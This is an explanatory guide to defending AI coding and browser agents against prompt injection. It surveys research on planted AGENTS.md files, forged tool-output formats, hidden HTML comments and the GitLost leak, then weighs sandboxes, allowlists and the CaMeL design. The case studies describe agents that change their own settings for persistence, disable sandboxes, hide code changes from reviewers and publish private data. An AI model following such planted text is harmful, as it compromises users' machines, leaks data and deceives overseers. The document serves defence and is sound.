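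Attackers can use better models too. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* describes how coding assistants such as Claude Code read the code of three defences, worked out their hidden assumptions and wrote attacks tailored to them. This raised attack success rates by up to 50 to 60 percent.

Developers often train models on attacks that have already worked, but a larger collection of such attacks does not always produce a more resistant model. He, Wang and colleagues tested this in *PIPETTE* in November 2026, using two automated attack generators on a small model, Qwen3-4B. PISmith succeeded at least once on 69 percent of 560 practice tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33 percent and produced 4,282. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection, rewarding it for finishing the user's task without obeying the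 attack. They tested both copies against three unfamiliar kinds of attack. The most effective kind hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 47.5 percent of tasks, compared with 27.5 percent for the other copy.

He and colleagues think the larger collection contained many rewordings of a few tricks, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished. Both generators had checks meant to encourage variety, but the checks measured differences in wording, so a generator could pass them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

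The larger collection produced the weaker agent in three of four setups, but the test used only 40 tasks. The main result, 19 hijacked tasks against 11, falls slightly short of the usual threshold for statistical significance if the two groups are treated as independent. In the other three setups, the difference was one or two tasks. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) adds that the researchers chose tasks where simple attacks had already beaten the unprotected model. The test also compared two trained agents with each other, so it doesn't show that either is worse than an untrained one.

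The same paper gives the objection some support. He and colleagues built a generator that earns extra reward for finding a new kind of trick, and combined it with a training method designed to keep the agent useful. After this training, adaptive attacks succeeded on 0 to 10 percent of the 40 tasks, depending on the model. The hardened Qwen3-4B also completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original.

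Better training therefore lowers the expected loss by making an agent less likely to obey. But people tend to give more capable agents more to do. If the chance of obedience falls to a tenth while access to payment systems makes a successful attack ten times as damaging, the expected loss stays the same. David C suggests that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

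### A filter can find the bad files

Several companies sell filters that inspect text before an agent reads it. If a filter could reliably remove hostile files, the agent could trust the rest.

The office email that worked on ChatGPT half the time shows why such attacks are difficult to filter out. Its sender mentioned a meeting the previous Thursday and a compliance system that would process the employee's details. To recognise the attack, a filter would need information about whether the meeting took place and whether the company uses that system. OpenAI compares recognising such attacks to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context, and reports that filters do not usually catch fully developed attacks.

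Tests of filters support that view. Nasr and colleagues attacked four filters with a search program that had access to each filter's verdict and confidence score. It succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against three of them and 71 percent against the fourth, PIGuard. In one successful attack, the planted text presented deleting a file as a step that company policy required whenever somebody rescheduled a meeting. A filter strict enough to block such sentences would also block much real office mail. Kao and colleagues tested 12 rule-based scanners and six language models on READMEs, and none could reliably detect planted steps without also flagging too many harmless files.

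David C is particularly wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways. But filters stop some crude attacks with little effort, and Nasr and colleagues recommend them as one part of a defence. It is dangerous to treat a file as safe because it has passed a filter. Passing the filter is evidence that the file contains no obvious attack, but it does not give the file's author any authority over the agent.

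OpenAI suggests handling the remaining risk the way a company handles customer service staff who can issue refunds. Some customers will deceive the staff, so the payment software limits how much they can refund any one customer.

### Agents have to follow some outside text

Much useful work involves following directions that a stranger wrote. For example, a user may ask an agent to install a program whose setup steps are in its README. An agent that ignored every instruction in every file would be useless for this.

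The rule allows an agent to follow instructions in a document when the user has told it to. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark for agents, includes a case in which the user asks the agent to read a tutorial on the programming language Rust and follow its setup steps. That request permits the agent to carry out the steps for setting up Rust. In the attack version, the tutorial also contains hostile instructions. Nobody with authority over the agent has asked it to follow those, even though they appear on the same page as the setup steps.

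The office email has no such backing. Its sender claimed to authorize the reader's assistant, but a sender cannot grant permissions that belong to the reader. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* makes the same distinction, allowing an agent to infer helpful steps but not to "invent new authority". When an agent finds an instruction in a file, it should check who gave it permission to follow that instruction. It does not have permission if the only evidence of it is in the file itself.

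Researchers have begun to build this distinction into software. In *DelegateGuard* (2026), the user's request limits which data an agent may use and where it may send the results. An agent that passes work to another agent can narrow these limits but not widen them. In the paper's example, an agent formatting a confidential contract clause encounters a planted instruction to send the text to an outside address. The software blocks this because the address is not a permitted destination, but still lets the agent return its summary to the user. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes a similar design, in which a hostile document may still influence an agent's reasoning but cannot add to what the agent is allowed to do.

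Limits of this kind do not help when the harmful step is part of what the user delegated. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) tested coding agents on setup documents that an attacker had edited to name the wrong software packages or the wrong download source. Installing packages is what the user asked for. The agents reliably caught crude misspellings, but some installed "azurecore" instead of the real "azure-core", and almost all missed changes to the download source. The same model could catch an attack in one harness and install the package in another.

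A user who tells an agent to follow a document therefore relies on its author for everything inside the task. Before telling an agent to follow a README, the user needs some reason to trust whoever can edit it, or an independent way to check the package names and download sources.

### False facts instead of commands

All the defences so far are meant to stop an agent from following a stranger's instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) showed that an attacker can often succeed without giving the agent any instructions. In agent data injection, the attacker plants false facts in a form that the model mistakes for reliable data from its own tools. The agent continues with the user's task and does harm because it relies on those facts.

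Much of what an agent reads mixes reliable and unreliable parts. When a tool fetches an email, the mail service fills in the sender's address, but the sender controls the body. The tool separates the two with punctuation such as quotation marks and braces. An attacker can write a body that imitates this punctuation and appears to contain a second email, from the user's colleague. Ordinary software would still read this as one email, but a model may read it as two. The imitation doesn't have to be exact. The trick still worked on GPT-5.2 in 39 percent of tests when dollar signs replaced the quotation marks, compared with 42 percent for a much closer copy.

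Choi and colleagues used this against commercial agents. Some browser agents receive a web page as a list in which every button has a number. They posted a product review containing a line that looked like a "Read More" button but had the number of the page's real "Buy Now" button. An agent summarising the reviews would try to click "Read More" and buy the product instead. The attack worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser. It failed on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which gives buttons random codes that an attacker can't easily predict.

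Another attack worked on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. The user asks the agent to review a pull request and merge it if the code is safe. In the pull request's description, the attacker includes text that imitates the agent's own record of fetching the code, but with harmless code in place of the real code. The agent approves the harmless code and merges the pull request, which contains malicious code.

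A third attack on the same three agents did use a command. The researchers forged a comment from a project's maintainer that recommended running the command as a fix. The agent ran it because the user had asked for the maintainer's fix, so the deception was about who wrote the comment.

Choi and colleagues compared this method with ordinary prompt injection by running both against an agent using GPT-5.2 in a simulated office. Planted commands succeeded in 0.2 percent of 935 attacks, and false data in 49.1 percent of 108. The gap may be partly because the data attacks were new. The researchers wrote them for this study but took the commands from an existing public benchmark. They also assumed that the attacker knew the format of the agent's data. GPT-5.2 is a year old, and newer models may do better.

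Defences that look for planted commands or off-task actions made little difference. A filter called Prompt Guard 2 flagged 326 of the 935 planted commands and none of the 108 data attacks. AlignmentCheck, which uses a second model to check whether each action fits the user's request, allowed 94 of the 108 because the actions fit the request. Several other defences cut the success rate to between 22 and 29 percent. Adding random codes to the names of data fields, for example, lowered it to 28.7 percent, while the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell only from 86.5 to 83.3 percent. Only the strict version of CaMeL, which tracks where each piece of data came from and restricts what the agent can do with untrusted data, stopped every attack. With it, the agent completed only 36.5 percent of its ordinary tasks.

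Even an agent that takes no orders from outside content therefore needs a better source than a stranger's text for facts about who wrote a comment, what a button does or whether a check has taken place. In the pull request attack, the harness's record of the tool calls it has carried out is such a source. A simple program could use it to refuse to merge any code that the agent had never fetched.

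## Sorting what the agent reads by who could have written it

The first practical step is to ask who could have written or changed each thing the agent reads, and whose agent will read it. A user can usually answer both questions without judging whether the text looks hostile.

The second question matters because the same words can be legitimate from one author and an attack from another. A maintainer who tells the project's own triage agent to skip an issue is configuring the agent, but Nakibly and Babo count it as an attack when an outsider tells that agent to skip a security check. They also point out that maintainers write the README that visitors' agents read, whereas anyone with an account can write an issue that the maintainers' agents read.

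### An inventory of sources

The table gives a default for each kind of material, which applies unless the user explicitly delegates more.

| What the agent reads | Who could have written or changed it | Default treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | The user | Follow it, but treat pasted text as its original author's |
| Web pages | The site's owner, and any visitor who can post a review or comment | Use as information |
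| READMEs and other documentation | The maintainers, and anyone whose pull request they accepted | Use as information; follow setup steps only if the user asks |
| Instruction files | Anyone who can change the folder, including programs that run there | Read the current version before starting the agent |
| Issues, pull requests and comments | Anyone with an account | Use as information; check the author of any claimed approval |
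| Source code and dependencies | The project's developers, and those of every package it uses | Use as information; decide separately whether to run it |
| Emails and attachments | Anyone who knows the address | Use as information |
| Downloaded files | The file's author, or a website the browser visited | Move the file you need to a clean folder, then use as information |
| Tool descriptions | The tool's developer | Install tools only from developers you trust |
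| Tool results | The tool's developer, and whoever wrote the data it fetched | Rely only on fields that the service itself fills in |
| Saved memory | The user, and the agent, which may have copied from anything it read | Trust each entry as much as its least trusted source |
| Reports from other agents | The other agent, and everyone whose text it read | Trust each report as much as its least trusted source |

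The list also applies outside GitHub. Underhill (2026) reports in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* that hidden text in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's platform for managing software projects, can get a coding agent to read sensitive data using the developer's permissions.

Source code belongs on the list because agents read the comments in it. Day, Yadlapalli and colleagues (2026), in *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants*, planted an instruction to run a script in open-source repositories, then asked an agent to explain the code. When the instruction was at the top of the README, the agent ran the script in 27 to 44 percent of sessions, most often in the repositories with the simplest structure. In a smaller test on ten repositories, an instruction in a source file succeeded 38 percent of the time when the file was two folder levels down and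 8.5 percent when it was four levels down, partly because the agent opened fewer of the deeper files. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that is weaker than current commercial ones, so these rates are better evidence of where an agent will come across planted text than of how often a newer model would obey it.

Tool descriptions are easy to overlook. Many agents get extra tools from MCP servers, programs that connect tools to agents through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. The server's developer writes a description of each tool for the model to read, so the developer's text can reach the agent before it uses the tool. Anthropic checks the connectors in its public directory against listing criteria, but it does not audit the security of any MCP server, according to its Claude Code documentation. Plugins can also add servers, so the list in a project's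 configuration file may be incomplete.

Saved memory and reports from other agents are harder to sort because an agent the user may trust wrote them, but their content may have come from someone else. For example, an agent might read a hostile web page on Monday and save a note that the company's invoices now go to a new address. On Tuesday, the note looks like the agent's own knowledge. Summaries have the same weakness. For most web pages, Claude Code has a separate model call read the page and passes only that call's answer to the main agent. This makes it harder for an attacker to get exact wording in front of the main agent, but the facts in the answer still come from the page.

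### Instruction files

An instruction file contains standing directions for a coding agent, such as how to run a project's tests. Codex, Cursor and several other agents share the AGENTS.md format, while Claude Code has its own file, CLAUDE.md. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* that since September 2026, Claude Code has also read AGENTS.md in projects without a CLAUDE.md. One planted AGENTS.md can therefore now reach users of Claude Code as well as users of the other agents.

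Agents are designed to follow instruction files such as AGENTS.md. In the harness that Day and colleagues used, AGENTS.md goes into the system context with the developer's standing instructions, so the agent receives it in every session. The agent has to choose to open a README, which it did in about 90 percent of sessions.

That influence can also protect a project. When Day and colleagues added an AGENTS.md file that forbade running scripts found in the repository, the success rate of instructions planted in READMEs fell from 25.7 to 10.2 percent.

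An owner who wrote the instruction file may not know what is in it today. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which the company's security team built a malicious software library and used it in a small program. A developer then asked Codex to change the program's greeting. When the library ran, it detected Codex's environment and wrote a new AGENTS.md. Codex followed the new file and added a five-minute delay to the program. It also added a code comment asking AI summarisers not to mention the delay, and the pull request summary left it out. A reviewer who relied on the summary would have missed the delay, though it was still visible in the code.

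OpenAI concluded in August 2025 that this did not add much risk, because an attacker who controls a library can already run code. NVIDIA calls that a fair assessment. Still, the test shows that any program that runs in the folder could have written an instruction file. NVIDIA recommends restricting write access to such files and alerting on unexpected changes. In a shared project, reading the changes to AGENTS.md after each update serves a similar purpose and takes little time.

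### The file in the Downloads folder

An instruction file can turn up outside any project. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* describes a case from October 2026 in which a coding agent on a customer's computer tried to install function-color, a known malicious package. The user had started the agent in the Downloads folder, and it was following an AGENTS.md file there. The company's monitoring software blocked the installation before any of the package's code ran.

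Nobody knows how the file got there, but the company showed that a website could have put it there. A web page can start a download without a click and choose the file's name and contents. Operating systems won't run a downloaded program until the user approves it, but an AGENTS.md is plain text, so that protection doesn't apply. David (2026) adds in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that the news site BleepingComputer tried the company's demonstration page in several browsers. Chrome, Edge and Firefox showed a download notice but saved the file without asking, while Brave asked first.

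The planted file was about 13 kilobytes long and looked like routine engineering guidelines, with the attack in one section near the end. According to *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Markovic, 2026), the length and dull tone helped, because Codex refuses a short request to install the package.

Forever Security ran the same file in an isolated virtual machine. When a user opens Codex in Downloads and gives it any task, Codex loads AGENTS.md before starting work. Following the file, Codex adds an entry to its own settings for a supposed "project tools" server, a program that Codex launches whenever it starts. This entry actually installs the malicious package, using a part of macOS that runs background jobs outside Codex's control. The file also contains instructions for Codex to start a second copy of itself with permission prompts and the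 sandbox switched off. Because the settings apply to the whole computer, every later Codex session runs the attacker's command, whichever folder the user opens and even if they delete AGENTS.md.

The attack worked on Codex in more than 90 percent of attempts, most of which used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator. For Claude Code, the researchers wrote a different file, a CLAUDE.md that asked the agent to route its traffic through what appeared to be the company's internal gateway. Claude Code made the change in about half of the attempts, which would send the user's login token to the attacker's server. The two rates are a poor basis for ranking the agents because the attacks and their goals were different, though the researchers found Claude Code much harder to fool.

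Forever Security, which sells monitoring for AI agents and has an interest in making the danger look widespread, reports that about half of its customers run a coding agent inside Downloads. Elsewhere in the same report, it makes the much weaker claim that half of companies have employees who run such assistants at all. However common the practice is, the attack requires only that someone start an agent in a folder that strangers can write to, which people do, for example, to tidy the folder or to work on a file they have just downloaded.

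Asking who could have written the files would have prevented this. Any website the browser visits can add a file to Downloads, so a user who wants help with a downloaded spreadsheet should move it to an empty folder and start the agent there.

### What a folder trust dialog settles

Coding agents check whether the user trusts a folder, but that trust also extends to files added later. Claude Code asks the first time a user starts it in a folder and remembers the answer. Codex follows an AGENTS.md only in a trusted folder. Markovic notes that Downloads counts as trusted once the user has worked there, so a file that arrives the next day is trusted too.

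Trusting a folder lets the agent load the project's configuration. It doesn't mean anyone has inspected the contents, and it gives no authority to the author of a README or a code comment inside. If the user starts Claude Code in their home directory, which usually contains all their personal files, it keeps the trust for that session only and asks again next time.

Trusting a project can also be dangerous before the model reads anything. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) shows that in both Codex and Claude Code, a trusted project's settings could make the computer run the project's code before the user had typed a request. Resistance to prompt injection would not have helped, because the model was not involved. Fake recruiters have already exploited this kind of trust in code editors by persuading developers to download and trust a malicious project as part of a job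 interview.

Some agents ask for more specific approval. Codex makes the user review each hook, a command that runs automatically at a set point in the agent's work, and asks again if the hook's definition changes. Claude Code has a separate prompt for MCP servers that a project defines, although some kinds of session skip it. But approving a hook's definition does not cover the script it runs, which someone could change later. Datadog Security Labs, whose parent company sells protection for coding agents, advises users to treat trusting a project like running its setup script. Users who would not run a stranger's script on their own machine should open the project in a disposable environment with no credentials.

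### Hidden text and how to see it

A person checking a file needs to see the same text as the agent, and the formatted page may not show all of it. Nakibly and Babo searched for text hidden in four ways:

- **HTML comments**, which GitHub does not display, hid the command in issue 28575.
- **Invisible Unicode** uses characters that have no visible shape. One set, the tag characters, has a counterpart for every letter on an English keyboard, so an attacker can spell out whole sentences that take up no space on the screen.
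- **Text in the background colour** is on the page, but the reader cannot make it out. On GitHub, an author can do this with white mathematical notation.
- **Styling rules** can shrink text to nothing or tell the browser not to show it. GitHub removes these rules, but package registries and some editors' previews apply them to the same README.

HTML comments are the most common way to hide text addressed to AI. In the two million READMEs that Nakibly and Babo examined, 107 repositories had such text, and 105 of them used HTML comments. One of the other two used styling rules, and the other used invisible Unicode to ask language models to praise a particular contributor's work. Invisible Unicode appeared in 1,777 READMEs, but nearly always for ordinary reasons, such as emoji or the spelling rules of Persian and Arabic. Its presence is a reason to decode it, but isn't by itself evidence of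 an attack.

A reader can see hidden text by opening the source instead of the formatted page. The "Raw" button on GitHub shows a file's source, and GitHub's command-line tool can print an issue's body exactly as its author submitted it. Browsers have a "View page source" command, and many email programs can show a message's original text. Pasting the full contents of a PDF or word-processor document into a plain text editor will usually reveal white text.

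Invisible Unicode characters don't show in the raw file either, so finding them requires an editor that marks them or a tool that prints each character's code. Some attackers also encode the hidden message, so a long string of apparently random letters inside a comment is worth checking. It is better to make these checks in an ordinary editor than to ask the agent whether the file is safe, since asking would put the text into the agent's context.

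A web page's source may still differ from what the agent received, because a site can send one version to people and another to agents. If the harness records what the agent fetched, that record is better evidence.

### Markers that anyone can forge

Removing every hidden comment before an agent reads an issue would be a simple defence, and it stopped all the GitHub attacks in Nakibly and Babo's replay. But it would also remove markers, the hidden notes that projects leave for their own agents. The census found markers in 178 projects, and their rate in new issues and pull requests grew fivefold from June to September 2026.

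In one project, several agents share a queue of issues. An agent that wants an issue posts a hidden claim in its thread with the agent's name and the time, waits eight seconds, then reads the thread again. The earliest claim wins, and the other agents move on. The project therefore doesn't need a separate scheduling system, but the claims are plain text in a public thread, so a stranger can view the source, copy the format and post one. Unless the agents check who posted the claim, they will skip the issue as if another agent had taken it.

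Forty-seven other markers, in ten projects, recorded that a change had passed review, was ready to merge or had skipped a check. If a script merges any pull request whose thread contains the approval marker, an attacker can post that marker on a malicious pull request to get it merged. Nakibly and Babo did not test whether the projects' software checks who posted a marker, and they found no attack that copied a project's real marker. In the closest case, the false note in a Microsoft project, the attacker claimed that an issue had passed review but used a made-up format.

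They advise filtering hidden text by author instead of by format, keeping what the project's own members and bots wrote and removing what outsiders wrote. GitHub labels each author's relationship to a project, but it labels organisation members whose membership is private as "contributors". A filter that accepts only members would therefore reject text from some real maintainers, while one that accepts all contributors would let in text from people with no authority over the project. A list of approved accounts avoids both problems.

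Nakibly and Babo recommend that approvals use a signal only maintainers can set, such as a label. This works only if no agent that reads strangers' text can set that label. In August 2026, someone filed three issues in an Azure project containing false triage instructions, meant to get the triage agent to change the labels on a pull request. When the researchers replayed the attack, GPT-5.6 Luna applied the attacker's labels.

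### What untrusted content may and may not do

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a crash that a stranger described in a bug report. The stranger wrote that the crash happens when a key contains special characters. The agent may use this as information, summarise the report for the user, and check the claim by running the program with such a key. None of this requires the stranger to have any authority.

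The report cannot authorise anything. A claim in it that the maintainers have approved a change is at most a reason to look for the approval where maintainers record it. Likewise, only the user can decide to skip confirmation, even for a job they might well want run. Nakibly and Babo found hidden text in the README of LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, an AI project, directing coding agents to download data, start a container and run a full training job "without asking the user for confirmation".

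The agent also may not widen its task because of the report. If the report contains instructions to fix the crash and then update the project's access keys, the agent needs a request from the user before updating the keys, even if the update sounds sensible.

Finally, outside content is not allowed to change the agent's settings, including its permissions, list of tools, instruction files and saved memory, because such changes outlast the session. In the Downloads case, one altered settings file let the attacker run a command in every later session.

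Anthropic and OpenAI both want their models to observe limits like these, but they define them differently. Anthropic begins with who is giving the instruction. *Claude's new constitution*, from January 2026, lists Claude's "principals" as Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and the end users. The sender of an email is not on the list, so Claude should treat an instruction in a shared email only as information about the email. The constitution relies mostly on judgment, and Anthropic hopes Claude will understand its situation well enough to work out any such rule itself.

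In the April 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) ranks instructions by level of authority, with higher levels overriding lower ones. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* summarises the order as platform, developer, user and guideline, with untrusted data last and "ignored by default". That presumably refers to instructions within the data, since a model that ignored the data itself could not summarise a web page. The first version of the Spec, which thezvi quotes, identified untrusted text by its form, and included anything in quotation marks or in a data format such as JSON, even in the user's own message.

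Both approaches lead to the same result for a stranger's email. Both also depend on the model knowing where text came from, so an instruction file can defeat them. When a harness loads an AGENTS.md from the Downloads folder, it presents the text as the project's standing instructions, and the model's context may not show that the file came from a website. The person starting the agent can check the folder for such files first.

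## Limiting what the agent can do before it reads anything

Sorting sources determines whose instructions an agent should follow, but the model can still follow the wrong ones. Limits on the agent's access still apply when it does. If the operating system doesn't let the agent's commands open a folder, a planted instruction to copy that folder will fail.

Course slides from the University of Texas at Austin divide an agent's permissions into what it can touch and when it must ask for permission. It makes sense to decide first what the agent can touch, because that limit holds even when the user is asleep or has stopped reading permission prompts.

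Limits also make an odd action easier to notice. An agent with open network access may contact dozens of addresses while installing software, and one more will not attract attention. If the user has permitted only three, a request to a fourth produces an error. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine an attack before it works, so failed tool calls can reveal the attack early.

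### An agent that sorts email from strangers

David C recommends that while a model is processing someone's text, it should have no more privileges than that person has. This rule came out of an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista.

Suppose a company's agent sorts the mail sent to its support address. A stranger can email that address, but can't read other customers' mail, search the address book or send mail as the company. Under the rule, the agent can't do those things either while it reads the stranger's message. It receives the text of one message and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "billing" or "fault". An ordinary program checks that the label is on the list and moves the message, so at worst a hostile email ends up in the wrong folder.

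The agent also needs a fresh context for each message. If it read twenty messages together, one hostile message could change the labels on the other nineteen, which its sender has no right to change. Because text the agent has read stays in its context, it shouldn't regain its wider privileges later in the same session.

The drawback is that this agent can't look up an order or write a reply based on earlier correspondence. The company can restore some of these abilities. If the mail service has verified the sender's address, a program could give the agent that one customer's order record, which the customer is entitled to see anyway. The agent could also draft a reply for an employee to check and send.

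*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) gives a similar principle: once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. An agent built this way can't take on arbitrary tasks. The paper argues that this limit is acceptable because general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees with the current class of models.

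### Read-only access

The simplest limit is to let the agent read but not change anything on its own. In Codex's read-only mode, the agent can read files and answer questions, but needs approval to edit a file, run a command or use the network. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says Codex recommends this mode for folders without version control, where a bad edit is harder to undo.

Read-only access does not prevent leaks, because an agent that can read private files and has any way to send text out can still publish their contents.

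Claude Code's Manual mode also starts with read-only permissions and asks before doing more. But only a permission prompt enforces its limit to the project folder. Anthropic notes that a shell command the user approves can still write anywhere the user's account can.

### A separate account or virtual machine

A user can give the agent its own account on the computer, without access to the user's private files. The agent can also have its own account on services such as GitHub, where the user decides which projects it can see and its actions appear under its own name. These accounts take some work to set up, and the user has to share each project with the agent.

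A virtual machine goes further because it is a simulated computer with its own operating system, so the agent sees only what the user copies into the machine or connects to it. A container is lighter but shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the host computer. The University of Cambridge says in a staff guide that attackers have escaped from containers through flaws in the shared kernel. To escape from a virtual machine, an attacker first has to break the separation that the hardware enforces.

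Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* rates the setup effort as high for a virtual machine and medium for a ready-made development container. The virtual machines that Anthropic hosts for subscribers need almost no setup. In any of these environments, an agent can still leak anything it can read if it has outgoing network access, and can still damage the project if it can write to it.

### A sandbox around commands

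Claude Code's sandbox runs on the user's machine and applies to the agent's shell commands and any programs they start. It uses features of macOS and Linux, and on Windows it works only inside the Linux subsystem. Codex has a similar sandbox with stricter defaults.

| Default on the user's own machine | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off until the user turns it on | On |
| Where sandboxed commands can write | Project folder and a temporary folder | Project folder and temporary folders |
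| Network access for sandboxed commands | No addresses permitted in advance | Off |
| Web access through the agent's own tools | Outside the sandbox, under permission rules | Search results from an index that OpenAI maintains |
| When the sandbox blocks a command | The agent may retry it outside the sandbox, with approval in most modes | The agent asks for approval |

The Claude Code sandbox has gaps that a user could easily miss. According to Anthropic, it doesn't cover the agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files, or local MCP servers, which run with the user's full access. By default, sandboxed commands can read almost every file on the computer, including those that hold credentials. If the sandbox can't start, perhaps because a required program is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user has set it to quit.

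The sandbox blocks commands from changing most of the files that Claude Code loads its settings and code from. Otherwise a command could change them to get more access in the next session, as the attack through the Downloads folder did with Codex's settings. AGENTS.md and a project's CLAUDE.md are not on the list of protected files, so a malicious library could apparently still plant instructions there.

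The main drawback of a sandbox is that some software stops working. The container program Docker is incompatible with Claude Code's sandbox, and so is Watchman, which the testing tool Jest uses. Users can exempt particular commands, but an exempted command runs with the user's full access. If that command runs a script from the project folder, the agent can edit the script and then run it outside the sandbox. Giving a program access to one more folder is safer than exempting it.

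### A list of permitted network addresses

A list of allowed sites limits where data can go. In Claude Code's sandbox, a command can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks the name of each site against the user's list. The list starts empty. When a command needs a new site, Claude Code normally asks the user or, in auto mode, a second model. A stricter setting refuses every site that is not on the list.

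Users often try to get the same protection by writing rules that match the text of commands. For example, a user might allow `curl`, a program that fetches web pages, only when the address begins with `http://github.com/`. Anthropic calls such rules fragile. This one fails to match a harmless request that puts an option before the address, and a permitted address could redirect to another site.

Rules that forbid a command have a similar weakness. A rule against commands that begin with `git push` will not stop a push with an option between `git` and `push`. Anthropic says such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program".

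A command's text may not show what the program will do. For example, `npm test` runs whatever tests the project contains, and one of them could upload a file. A rule that allows `npm test` based on its text can't stop the upload once the command starts. The sandbox checks network connections, so it can block the upload regardless of which command started it.

The two kinds of rule can also conflict. When the sandbox blocks a command, Claude Code may retry it outside the sandbox, and an allow rule that matches the command also approves the retry. An allow rule for `curl` can therefore let it bypass the network list without a prompt. Users can prevent this by turning off retries outside the sandbox.

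Network lists also have weaknesses. A large site such as github.com hosts pages that anyone can create, so permitting it gives an attacker somewhere to send data. By default, Claude Code's proxy checks the name of the site a program requests but doesn't inspect the encrypted traffic, so there are ways to disguise the real destination. Some software, including most database drivers, ignores the proxy and can't connect even to a permitted site.

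Someone also has to maintain the list. OpenAI (2026) says its administrators permit the sites that staff normally need when using Codex and block some others, such as the text-sharing site Pastebin. Codex has to ask before it contacts an unfamiliar site.

### Credentials kept outside the session

An agent can't leak a password it never receives. In Codex's cloud version, secrets are available only while a setup program installs the software a project needs, and Codex removes them before the agent starts. This works well for a password needed only to download a private package during setup, but not for one the agent needs later.

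Claude Code can hide a credential from the commands that need it. A command receives a placeholder, and a proxy substitutes the real credential when the command sends a request to a permitted site. A planted instruction to print the credential would reveal only the placeholder.

The proxy has to decrypt traffic to make the replacement, and this decryption is still experimental. On macOS, Claude Code can't mask a credential stored in a file, so it blocks commands from reading the file, which prevents some tools from logging in. The user should also name the sites that may receive each token, because otherwise the proxy will send it to every permitted site.

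Hiding a token doesn't limit what the agent can do with it. A command that uses a masked GitHub token can still delete or publish anything the token allows. GitLost shows that the token itself needs narrow permissions.

### GitLost

In July 2026, Levi's *GitLost* described an attack on GitHub Agentic Workflows, a service that lets teams write automated workflows in plain English for an AI agent to carry out. Levi works for Noma Security, which sells protection for AI agents.

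The workflow started whenever someone assigned an issue in a public repository. The agent read the issue's title and body and could post a public comment in reply. It also had read access to the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

Levi's team opened an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive after a customer meeting. They needed no special access or programming skill. An automated step assigned the issue, which started the workflow. The agent fetched the READMEs from the public repository and a private one, then posted both in a public comment. GitHub's guardrails against this kind of leak did not stop it. The attack was a demonstration, and Levi reports no theft by criminals.

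The best single limit would have been giving the agent read access only to the public repository where the issue appeared. The agent could still have obeyed the stranger, but it would have had nothing private to publish. This limit also follows from the rule about privileges, since the stranger who opened the issue had no right to read the private repository.

Most of the other limits would have failed:

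| Limit | Would it have stopped the leak? |
|---|---|
| Read access to the public repository only | Yes |
| No public comments | Yes, but the agent could no longer answer issues |
| No ability to edit files | No, because the agent only needed to read and comment |
| A virtual machine | No, because the private README was on GitHub |
| A list of permitted addresses | No, because the workflow needs access to GitHub |
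| A hidden token | No, because the agent could use the token without seeing it |

UT Austin's *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta* uses a framework from Willison to give a quick way to choose which limit to place on an agent. An attacker can steal data through an agent only if it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside, so removing any one of these prevents the theft. A workflow that answers public issues has to read untrusted content and post public comments, so the team has to remove its access to private data. The agent then can't use private code to answer a public question. A team that needs such answers could have the agent send drafts to a maintainer instead of posting them.

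### Removing hidden comments

Deleting HTML comments before the agent reads an issue takes a few lines of code, and it stopped every attack in Nakibly and Babo's replay. It would not have stopped GitLost, because that attack's instructions were visible. It would also miss the example email in UT Austin's slides, which hides its instructions with a styling rule instead of a comment. The filter is worth using on public issues, but it doesn't justify giving the agent more access.

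### Designs that separate planning from reading

Some tasks, such as summarising meeting notes and emailing them to a colleague, need private data, untrusted content and outside communication. For these tasks, researchers have designed agents in which the model that chooses the actions never reads the untrusted text.

The best known is CaMeL, which researchers at Google and the Swiss university ETH Zurich published in 2025. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works. For the meeting notes, it would go through these steps:

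1. A planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, gets a summary and sends it to the colleague.
2. An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs the plan and fetches the notes.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and writes the summary. The planning model doesn't see the result.
4. The interpreter sends the summary to the colleague.

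CaMeL guarantees that the agent makes only the tool calls its plan allows. For example, if an agent is summarizing notes, an instruction planted in them can spoil the summary but can't add a step that emails it to someone else.

That guarantee is not enough if the user asks the agent to send the notes to the organiser named in them. The plan would then take the address from the notes, where an attacker could have changed it. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how CaMeL's data tracking also records who may read each piece of data. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a policy, which could block private notes from going to an unapproved address. This protection depends on someone having written a good policy.

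An attacker may also influence which part of a plan the agent follows. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer screen. These agents' plans need about ten times as many tool calls and branches as plans for simpler agents, because the planning model has to prepare for whatever might appear. Hostile content on the screen can't add a branch, but it can steer the agent into the wrong one.

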